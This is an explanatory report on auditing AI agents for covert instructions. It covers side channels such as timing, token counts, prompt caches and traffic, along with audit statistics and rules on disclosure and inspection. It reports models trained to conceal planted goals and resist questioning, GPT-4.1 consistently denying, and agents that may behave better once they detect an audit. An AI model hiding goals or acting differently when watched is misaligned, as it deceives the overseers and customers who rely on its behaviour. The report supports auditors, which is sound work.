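Most of these games planted the goal by training, while a company that rents a model usually steers it with a prompt, so the results about confession probably carry over only in part. An agent can copy a prompted goal from its input, whereas a model trained on examples of a behaviour may be unable to describe it. In *AuditBench*, models trained on written descriptions of a behaviour confessed more readily than those trained on examples. Red teams also trained their models specifically to resist questioning, while someone who writes only a prompt can at most tell the agent to keep quiet. Direct questioning may therefore work better on prompted goals than most of the games suggest, though GPT-4.1's consistent denials show that it won't always work.

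Results about activation conditions should carry over better, because a prompt can set a narrow condition as easily as training can. However, a commercial condition, such as a customer's complaint, is usually easier to guess than Lamerton and Roger's.

The divergence of 0.0043 nats per token is a poor estimate of how much a prompted goal would change a model's outputs. It results from training on tens of thousands of conversations, and a covert sentence in a long prompt could affect unrelated replies much less, or in a different way. None of these studies tested this by giving the same model the same goal, once by training and once by prompt, then measuring the divergence and running the same audit on both versions.

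## Timing, length and network traffic as evidence

The time a reply takes to arrive, the number of tokens it uses and the sizes of its encrypted packets are all side channels. Security researchers use this term for signals whose information comes from how a system works rather than from the content of its output.

Most research on these signals concerns an eavesdropper who can't read the conversation. An auditor can read the replies she receives, so she gains nothing by working out their topic from packet sizes. These signals help her only if they carry information about the hidden instruction that the replies lack.

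### Covert channels, timing attacks and templates

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program could encode data in the bill for its services, or vary its disk use so that another program can detect changes in the computer's speed. Lampson called the second kind of path, which was not intended for communication, a covert channel. An auditor faces the reverse situation, in which the owner is hiding something from the customer and the customer hopes a bill or a delay will reveal it.

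In 1996, the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that a device can unintentionally leak a secret through the time its computations take. A common way of computing with a private key needs an extra multiplication for every 1 among the key's bits, so the time depends on the key. In Kocher's attack, the attacker guesses the bits one at a time and checks each guess against many measured times.

Suresh Chari, Josyula Rao and Pankaj Rohatgi described template attacks in 2002. The attacker takes a device identical to the target, loads it with known keys and records its power consumption for each. These recordings show the typical signal and noise for every key value. The attacker then records the target's power consumption, sometimes only once, and picks the key that makes that recording most probable.

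| Template attack | Audit of an agent |
|---|---|
| Identical device | Reference model |
| Keys the attacker loads | Instructions the auditor writes |
| Recording of power or timing | Replies, or signals that accompany them |
| Measurement noise | Random choice of words |
| Secret key | Hidden instruction |

The comparison works well for secrets with a known format, such as the numbers that Fairoze and colleagues' decoders recovered. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values, so an attacker who can treat the bytes separately needs 4,096 templates instead of 2^128. The attacker can then confirm the key by decrypting a message with it.

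Unlike an encryption key, a hidden instruction doesn't divide into such parts. Many wordings have the same effect, and an auditor has nothing like a decrypted message to prove her guess right. An instruction about regulators may also affect very few replies, whereas a device uses its key in every encryption.

### Response time

Providers speed up language models with methods that work better on some texts than on others. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, so predictable text arrives faster.

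Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones. By recording the timing and sizes of packets from ChatGPT's website, they could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80 per cent of the time. They also identified the language of a reply, out of ten possible languages, 48 to 49 per cent of the time. These results reveal the user's topic or language but do not reveal the deployer's instructions.

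In another experiment, Carlini and Nasr used timing to learn part of a prompt. They gave an open model a secret number and told it not to reveal it. The attacker could add a question to the prompt but saw only the timing of the answer. They searched for questions that the large model could answer and the small one couldn't, so that the delay depended on the answer. With the best wording, the attacker could tell from the delay whether the number began with a given digit 97 per cent of the time. An auditor who can read the answer doesn't need the delay, and if the agent refuses regardless of the digit, she probably can't learn anything from the delay either.

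Timing could still add evidence beyond the text itself. In speculative decoding, both models read the hidden prompt, so a sentence that closely follows the prompt's wording might arrive unusually fast. Carlini and Nasr did not test this. An auditor would also have to keep remeasuring the reference model. In Carlini and Nasr's month-long test, a classifier trained on the first day stayed accurate for Claude, slowly got worse for GPT-4 and suddenly dropped to chance accuracy for GPT-3.5.

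### Billed token counts

Developers usually pay for each token a model processes, including tokens in text the provider adds. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked many models for today's date without sending a system prompt. The bill listed 12 input tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. Grok's surplus of 1,235 tokens was the same for every message. From the second request on, 1,152 of Grok's input tokens came from a cache of text the provider had already processed, so most of the added text is fixed. Parikh could not see the added text or tell whether it came from the model's developer or from OpenRouter, the gateway that carried the requests.

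A token count gives a prompt's length almost without noise. Inserting WhatsApp's sentence about regulators into an otherwise unchanged prompt would raise the count by about 15 tokens on the next request. None of the behavioural tests described earlier has been shown to detect such a small addition. An auditor could also count the tokens in a published prompt, allow for the fixed formatting around it and check whether the billed count is higher. But a longer list of opening hours would also raise the count, and a covert sentence that replaced a harmless one of the same length would leave it unchanged. By any of the earlier measures, including min-entropy leakage, a count between 0 and 2,000 carries at most 11 bits about the prompt.

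Token counts can also help identify the model, because models divide text into tokens differently. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three messages. These counts exactly match those of Google's Gemma 4, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The service's replies also named Gemma 4 as the model in two of three attempts.

A normal bill doesn't rule out hidden additions. GPT-5 and four other models gave Parikh the correct date although their bills listed only 11 or 12 tokens, so the date must have reached them in some way other than through those tokens. Providers also report the counts themselves. *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that dishonest providers could overstate counts and still pass three recently proposed checks. A provider that wanted to hide a prompt could presumably understate them.

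Most major providers also bill for an agent's full reasoning but return only the answer or a summary, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). An agent that weighs a covert instruction might reason for longer, but so might one with different settings or a different model. Parikh compared two services that claimed to run the same DeepSeek model and had the same 79-token surplus. When asked about the date and their instructions, one used 2,100 to 3,800 reasoning tokens and the other used 42 to 485.

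### Cache hits

Many requests to a model begin with the same text, such as a company's system prompt. Providers can store the intermediate results for that text and reuse them when another request starts the same way, which shortens the wait for the first token. If different customers share the cache, a short wait can reveal that someone else recently sent the same opening text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a timing test for prompt caching. One account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sends a prompt that shares the first 95 per cent. The researchers compared 250 response times for these partly repeated prompts with 250 for entirely new ones. In September and October 2024, they detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of the 8 shared a cache among all their customers. Each test cost at most $8.44. After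 the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes.

An auditor could use the cache to check a candidate prompt word for word. She would send it to the same model and see whether its opening is already cached. A hit would be strong evidence that her candidate is the real prompt. If the provider reports how many tokens came from the cache, she could also see roughly where the real prompt departs from her version.

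She could not easily use the cache to discover an unknown instruction. Gu and colleagues considered guessing another user's prompt one token at a time but couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. A single wrong token ends the match, and each guess is itself cached, which makes the measurement hard to repeat. Detection also fell to chance as the shared opening became shorter. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) adds that the signal's strength depends on model size, system load and hardware, although Gu and colleagues found no clear effect of model size at the one provider where they tested this.

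Gateways can reopen the cache side channel after providers have closed it. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found in late 2025 that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept their direct customers' caches separate. But OpenRouter sent its users' requests under its own credentials, so the providers treated those users as one customer. Groq reported cache hits for every request that began the same way as another user's prompt, and OpenAI did so for 4.8 per cent of such requests. Response times showed that Fireworks also shared caches between OpenRouter users. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider credentials.

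### Tool calls

An agent's tool calls can reveal much more than its timing can, because they are part of its behaviour. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) defines a trace as an ordered list of the tools called, with the server that ran each one, the data the agent sent and the result. The study uses these traces to infer facts about the user, but they can also show what the agent is trying to do. In the earlier example of an agent that favours one supplier, the trace would show that the agent never searched the other catalogues, a fact its final report left out.

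Of the signals in this section, only a tool call can directly show an agent pursuing a goal. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that standard benchmarks missed a hidden call planted in an open model, while a small classifier that inspected calls as the agent made them caught every instance. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 82.8 per cent of commercial agent platforms show tool calls but hide the model's reasoning. The number and order of calls alone are weaker evidence, because a harder task may simply require more searches.

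### Encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the text of a reply but normally not its length. When a model sends its answer a few tokens at a time, an eavesdropper sees a sequence of packet sizes and pauses. To test what this sequence reveals, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, sent 28 models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, their classifiers identified the money-laundering conversations with an average precision above 97 per cent. Average precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are about money laundering, averaged over all detection rates.

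McDonald and Bar Or also project that for 17 models an eavesdropper could find a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. The paper's precision figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations, which is too few to support this claim. Even with no false alarms in 2,300 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.13 per cent. At that rate, fewer than 2 per cent of the conversations the eavesdropper flagged would concern the topic.

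Traffic can also identify the model or the task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic from ten models that they ran themselves. Their classifier identified the right model 96 per cent of the time. From the reply's traffic alone, it identified which of six kinds of request the user had made 67 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. For teams of agents working together, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing about 85 per cent of the time. Adding instructions before and after the user's request lowered the accuracy of identifying the model from 93 to 70 per cent. This shows that added text changes the traffic, but the researchers did not try to work out what the text said.

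*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) closely follows the template method, profiling known agents in simulated conversations and then looking for the same patterns in other people's traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which reports an F1 score of 0.866 for this method, notes that it requires a recording point on the network and trained classifiers for each agent and provider. The method gives a probable name for the agent but does not reveal its instructions or goal.

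### Noise, batching and padding

Ordinary noise in response times is enough to hide a short covert instruction from an auditor who has no other evidence. In Fahey's tests of Fireworks through OpenRouter, reusing about 3,900 tokens saved 42 to 49 milliseconds, or about 0.01 milliseconds per token. At that rate, a 15-token sentence would delay a reply by less than 0.2 milliseconds. If response times had a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, an auditor who accepted 5 per cent false alarms and 1 per cent misses would need to time about three million requests each to the agent and the reference model to detect that sentence. To detect a prompt as long as Grok's 1,235-token surplus, she would need about 450 requests to each.

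Noise in response times doesn't hide information that the provider reports directly. Gu and colleagues could not detect DeepSeek's cache from response times, but DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens that had come from it.

Providers can also disguise their traffic by adding random text to each packet (padding), sending several tokens together (batching) or mixing in fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested these defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Padding lowered the attack's average precision from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, batches of five tokens from 98.2 to 94.8, and fake packets from 98.1 to 93.3. Batching worked much better for most of the other models they tested. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while some other providers declined to.

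Sending output at a steady rate removes the timing signal completely. Carlini and Nasr calculated that sending one packet every 80 milliseconds, with empty packets to fill the gaps, would add less than 10 per cent to the traffic and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. Giving each user a separate cache prevents one user from detecting another's prompt. Gu and colleagues expect this to preserve much of the benefit of caching, but *CachePrune* (2026) argues that it would sharply reduce the number of cache hits and use more memory.

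### What an auditor may look at

An auditor can normally time her own conversations and record their traffic, subject to the service's terms. Recording other people's traffic usually requires their consent or legal authority. Probing a shared cache for a deployer's prompt is risky because it uses a security flaw to learn what another customer sent. Gu and colleagues avoided this by using their own accounts for both sides of their tests, as did Fahey.

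What she can see also depends on her relationship with the agent:

| Signal | Customer in a chat window | Developer who pays for the model | Organisation that runs the agent on its own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token and cache counts | Usually not | Usually | If it pays for the model |
| Tool calls | Only what the deployer displays | Calls to the developer's own tools | Calls that run on its computers |
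| Encrypted traffic | Her own | Its own | Traffic on its network |

Token counts therefore often don't reach the person who wants to audit the prompt. A company that builds a support bot sees the counts on its bill but already knows the prompt, and its customers never see the bill. Counts are most useful to a developer who suspects that a model provider or gateway has added text. A customer of a bot like WhatsApp's would have only response times and her own traffic, neither of which would realistically reveal a sentence about regulators. An employer whose staff use an agent on company computers has a much better chance of finding a covert goal, because it can inspect the agent's tool calls.

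## Carrying out an output-only audit of another company's agent

An outside auditor usually has only the agent's replies, so the audit depends heavily on planning. Suppose a consumer group suspects that a company's support bot steers locked-out customers away from the data protection regulator, as WhatsApp's notes instructed. The group can test this without the company's help, but it must make most of its decisions before collecting any replies.

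### A procedure in seven steps

1. State the hypothesis. The group writes down what it expects, for example that the bot names a regulator less often than a similar bot without the instruction when a locked-out customer asks how to delete an account. It also fixes the number of replies and the threshold for calling a difference real.
2. Identify the base model. Requests such as picking a letter or a colour can do this for a few cents, but most methods assume that the agent's prompt and settings hardly affect the result. *AdaptPrint* (2026) questions this assumption for long and varied prompts. The group should therefore try its method on known models running realistic support prompts. If two candidates remain, it can run the audit with both.
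3. Build a reference model. The group writes a support prompt with the routine instructions it thinks the bot has and adds the company's public help pages. A second version also tells the model not to give legal advice. If the bot behaves like the second version, the group may have found only a cautious bot.
4. Choose requests where the suspected goal would matter, along with similar ones where it wouldn't. The group can try out requests on the reference model with and without the suspected instruction and keep those whose answers differ most. Chen and colleagues found that a simple rule for selecting requests raised the AUC by 0.12 when the suspect agent ran on a different model.
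5. Sample over time. If the reference model names a regulator in 60 per cent of answers, the group needs about 56 answers from each source for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 30 per cent, with 5 per cent false alarms. It should spread these over several accounts and a few weeks, so that it doesn't mistake a one-day fault for a policy.
6. Test on fresh data. If the group looks for 40 possible biases at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will look real by luck. It can use the first batch of replies to find a suspicion, but it needs new replies to test it.
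7. Report error rates. The group runs the whole procedure on bots it has built itself, some with the ban and some without. If it flags none of 60 clean bots, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, it would need about 300 clean bots.

The report should also give the smallest effect the audit was likely to detect. With 56 answers from each source, the group would probably miss a fall from 60 to 50 per cent, so a negative result wouldn't show that the bot has no instruction about regulators.

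### Three commissions of very different difficulty

The consumer group had a specific suspicion, but other clients may ask an auditor to check a prompt the deployer has declared, watch for unannounced changes, or find out whether an agent has any covert goal.

| Commission | What the auditor starts with | What a positive result means | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a declared prompt | The prompt and often the base model | The agent doesn't behave as it would under that prompt alone | The prompt fits the requests tested, but the deployer may have added a line |
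| Watch for silent changes | The agent's earlier replies | Something changed, probably for a routine reason | Any change was too small or too narrow to detect |
| Search for an unspecified covert goal | Only the agent | A lead that needs an audit of its own | Very little |

Checking a declared prompt is easiest because the auditor can turn each instruction into a test and run the prompt on a reference model. In 288,000 responses from four model families, Chen and colleagues found that the choice of prompt explained 24.4 per cent of the variation in outputs. If a company declares a completely different prompt from the one it uses, the auditor should therefore see large differences in the outputs, but a single undeclared sentence would be much harder to detect.

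To watch for changes, an auditor can compare the agent's earlier and later responses to the same requests. The auditor doesn't need a reference model or the name of the base model to do this.

An auditor who doesn't know what goal she is looking for could search indefinitely, but she can narrow the search by asking who would gain from a hidden instruction. For a support bot, she might list 20 possible instructions, such as to discourage refunds, hide a cheaper plan or praise the owner's other products.

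With 20 hypotheses, she would have to test each at a false-alarm rate of 0.25 per cent to keep the overall rate at about 5 per cent. In the earlier example, this raises the number of answers needed per hypothesis from 56 to about 100, or about 2,000 in total. That many answers is feasible to collect, but the tests cover only the goals she thought of.

### False alarms from 200 agents

An auditor who checks 200 agents every week makes 10,400 comparisons a year, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes. White and colleagues report two sets of error rates for their fingerprinting classifier. In the less favourable set, the classifier has a true-positive rate of 76.1 per cent and a false-positive rate of 7.3 per cent with 50 conversations per agent.

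In that study, a "positive" means that two conversations came from the same agent. An auditor looking for changes therefore gets a false alarm when the classifier fails to recognise an unchanged agent, which happens 23.9 per cent of the time. If no agent changed, she would get about 2,490 false alarms a year (10,400 × 0.239). The 7.3 per cent is the share of changed agents that she would miss. Mistaking it for the false-alarm rate would give an estimate of only about 760 false alarms a year (10,400 × 0.073).

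A second, independent test with the same error rates would help. The last two columns of the table apply if the auditor acts only when both tests indicate a change. The second and third rows come from the paper's more favourable set, at two thresholds.

| Error rates used | Unchanged agents flagged | Changes missed | False alarms a year | False alarms with two tests | Changes missed with two tests |
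|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less favourable set | 23.9% | 7.3% | 2,490 | 590 | 14% |
| More favourable set | 3.8% | 4.8% | 390 | 15 | 9% |
| More favourable set, stricter about what counts as a match | 10.1% | 1.0% | 1,050 | 110 | 2% |

The second test can be a different kind from the first. A permutation test on new replies lets the auditor choose the false-alarm rate. At 1 per cent, it would reduce 2,490 false alarms to about 25, though it would also miss some real changes.

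These reductions assume that the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose a quarter of the agents vary so much between conversations that the classifier never recognises them, while it always recognises the rest. Repeating the test would then remove no false alarms, because the same 50 agents would fail every week. To guard against this, the auditor can compare each agent with itself over a period without known changes, then set a separate threshold for each.

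Such calibration would matter in practice. White and colleagues tested their classifier on real airline chatbots. In the strictest version of the test, which combined 50 comparisons, it recognised only 60 per cent of the pairs that came from the same chatbot. At that rate, an auditor checking 200 unchanged agents in a week would flag about 80 of them.

### Practical obstacles

The auditor may not have access to the base model, either because the company uses a private one or because the provider has retired it, as xAI did with two Grok models in May 2026. She can then compare the agent's answers to two requests that differ in one detail. For example, she could ask a shop's bot where to complain about a courier that lost a parcel, and where to complain about the shop itself. If the bot often names an outside body for the courier but never for the shop, she has evidence of a bias without needing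 a reference model. The two cases may differ for legitimate reasons, however, so she would want to ask other shops' bots the same two questions.

If the company updates its agent partway through an audit, the auditor ends up with replies from two different agents. She should record the time of every reply and send the same few requests at intervals throughout the audit. If the answers to those requests shift, she has to analyse the earlier and later replies separately, which leaves fewer replies for each analysis.

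Personalisation is harder to deal with, because a new account lacks the purchase history and stored notes that can shape an agent's replies to a real customer. Customers could donate their own conversations, which would include replies that the auditor's test accounts can't obtain. But people who feel badly treated are probably more likely to donate, so the auditor can't use donated conversations to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

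Companies also limit how many messages an account can send. The weekly check of 200 agents would take 10,000 conversations, or 80,000 customer messages if each had eight, as White and colleagues' airline conversations did. White and colleagues held only 250 conversations and spaced them out to avoid burdening the airlines' services.

Terms of service may forbid automated conversations, multiple accounts or false personal details. White and colleagues gave fictitious names and booking references when the chatbots asked for them, and made no real bookings. They recommend limiting such work to commercial services and suspected criminal operations, and stopping if a conversation reveals someone's private history. An auditor should get legal advice before starting, because breaching the terms could lose her the accounts she needs and give the company a reason to dismiss her findings.

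An agent, or the software around it, may also detect the audit and behave better, even if the auditor writes the way customers do. The auditor can check for this directly by comparing the agent's answers to test accounts with its answers in conversations donated by real customers. If the answers to nearly identical questions differ, the company may be treating the auditor specially, though personalisation could also explain the difference.

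### Whether outside testing is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, the ability to send requests and read replies. It distinguishes this from white-box access, which includes the model's weights and activations, and from outside-the-box access to information such as code, training data, documentation and deployment details.

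The central argument against relying on outputs alone is that a system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Without further assumptions, any finite number of tests can reveal faults but can't guarantee how the system will behave on the remaining inputs. The auditor's choice of requests also biases the result, and a company that knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

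An auditor with only black-box access can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a support bot never mentions regulators, the cause could be its prompt, its training or a filter that removes such mentions from its replies. Asking the bot won't settle this, because language models often give inaccurate explanations of how they reached a decision.

The experiments with planted goals support much of this argument. For example, Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing until they knew the politician's name. But white-box access doesn't always solve the problem. If a prompt set the goal, an auditor would learn nothing about it from the weights alone, because the same weights may serve thousands of other companies. She would need to see the prompt and the other text the model received, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information.

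*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives evidence about the particular system in use, doesn't depend on how the system works inside, and lets an auditor try new cases instead of relying on old records. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect the system's behaviour in practice. This is true only if the company treats the auditor and its customers the same way, which Meta reportedly did not do when Japanese regulators searched its ad library.

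The two papers are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. Testing also suits outsiders because they can start without the company's permission. In May 2025, for example, anyone with an account on X could see that Grok had changed. An auditor who depends on a company's cooperation may have to accept its conditions, and Casper and colleagues note that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see.

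Outside testing is also a useful check on audits with more access. An inspector can read the prompt file, but what the live system gives customers may not match it. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state their access and methods so that readers don't mistake a limited test for a thorough one.

### What disclosure rules show auditors

None of the main disclosure arrangements in the United States or the European Union gives independent auditors a general right to read deployers' prompts.

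Some companies voluntarily publish the prompts for their own products, including Anthropic for its chat products and xAI for Grok. An airline or bank that builds a bot on Claude or Grok writes a separate prompt, which the model's developer doesn't publish.

US procurement guidance comes closer to requiring disclosure. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is a White House budget office memorandum to federal agencies that buy language models. Under one of its principles, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A hidden political instruction would plainly violate that principle.

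The memorandum doesn't require agencies to ask for the system prompt, however. They must request four things from a vendor: an acceptable-use policy, user guides, a way for users to report bad outputs, and summary documents about the model, system or data. System prompts are on a separate list of items that an agency may request if it thinks it needs more. That list also includes prompts added by a vendor that resells another company's model. In either case, the vendor discloses the prompt to the agency buying the product, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish it. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

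The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, has since drafted a contract clause based on these principles. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June 2026 version, which prohibited contractors from introducing ideological bias through means including system prompts and retrieved documents. It also let the government run unannounced automated tests without revealing its benchmarks in advance, and required 30 days' notice of planned material changes, such as replacing a model.

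Such tests would be output-only audits with legal backing. The government would not have to worry about terms of service, and the contractor would have less opportunity to prepare. The notice requirement could also help an agency interpret an alarm, because an unannounced model change might itself breach the contract. But the draft did not require contractors to reveal source code, weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A contractor could argue that its system prompt is a trade secret.

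The final clause may differ from the June draft. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA took in some public comments and issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the clause was due to take effect on 19 October.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require deployers to publish the system's instructions. The documentation it requires is mainly for regulators and for businesses that build on or use a model, so an independent auditor can't rely on it to see a prompt.

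In the newest arrangement, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each auditor is to "monitor model safety", and the companies will also announce controls to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

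The published commitments don't mention the prompts that deployers write. An auditor hired by OpenAI could examine its models closely and never see the prompt an airline wrote for one of them. Meta both develops models and owns WhatsApp, so its auditor could in principle examine the support bot's instructions, but the commitments don't require it.

### Signed records, attested hardware and inspection

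Three other approaches could give auditors better evidence about a prompt without making it public, but all need the deployer or its model provider to cooperate.

| Approach | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed prompt record | Which text the signer recorded, and when | Whether the agent used that text, unless the signer saw the model's full input |
| Hardware attestation | Which software, and possibly which prompt, a machine was running | Text that the software fetched later |
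| Confidential inspection | What the instructions say and what they do | Changes after the inspector leaves |

To create a signed prompt record, the deployer computes a hash of the prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It digitally signs the hash, adds the time and publishes the result. Nobody can read the prompt from the hash, especially if the deployer first adds a random value to prevent guessing. If a regulator later demands the prompt, the deployer can't substitute a cleaner version, because its hash wouldn't match the published one. Such a record would have shown that Grok's prompt changed in the early hours of 14 May 2025, but not the text of the new line.

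A dishonest deployer could sign one prompt and use another. The model's provider would be a better signer, because it receives everything the deployer sends to the model. It could sign the complete input for each reply, including retrieved documents. That would cover a case like WhatsApp's, which would not have shown up in a record of the system prompt alone.

Hardware attestation replaces some of this trust in the signer with trust in a chip. A suitable processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer installed. If the hash also covers the prompt, a customer's device can check that the reply came from a machine running the approved prompt. The method doesn't show whether the prompt is acceptable, so someone still has to read it. The provider also has to run its models on such hardware, and a flaw in the chip could make the check unreliable.

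Only inspection lets someone judge what an instruction means. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to protect the company's secrets during an inspection. Auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, sign contracts with penalties for leaks, or run their tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model. Other industries already have similar practices. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities, and US law requires financial auditors to avoid conflicts of interest.

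An inspector with this access could remove a suspicious sentence from the prompt, send the same requests again and measure how the replies change. This would separate the sentence's effect from those of the model, the routine instructions and the company's filters. An outside auditor can only approximate this test. The inspector could then record the hash of the prompt she approved, and signed records or attested hardware would let others check that later replies were generated with the same prompt.
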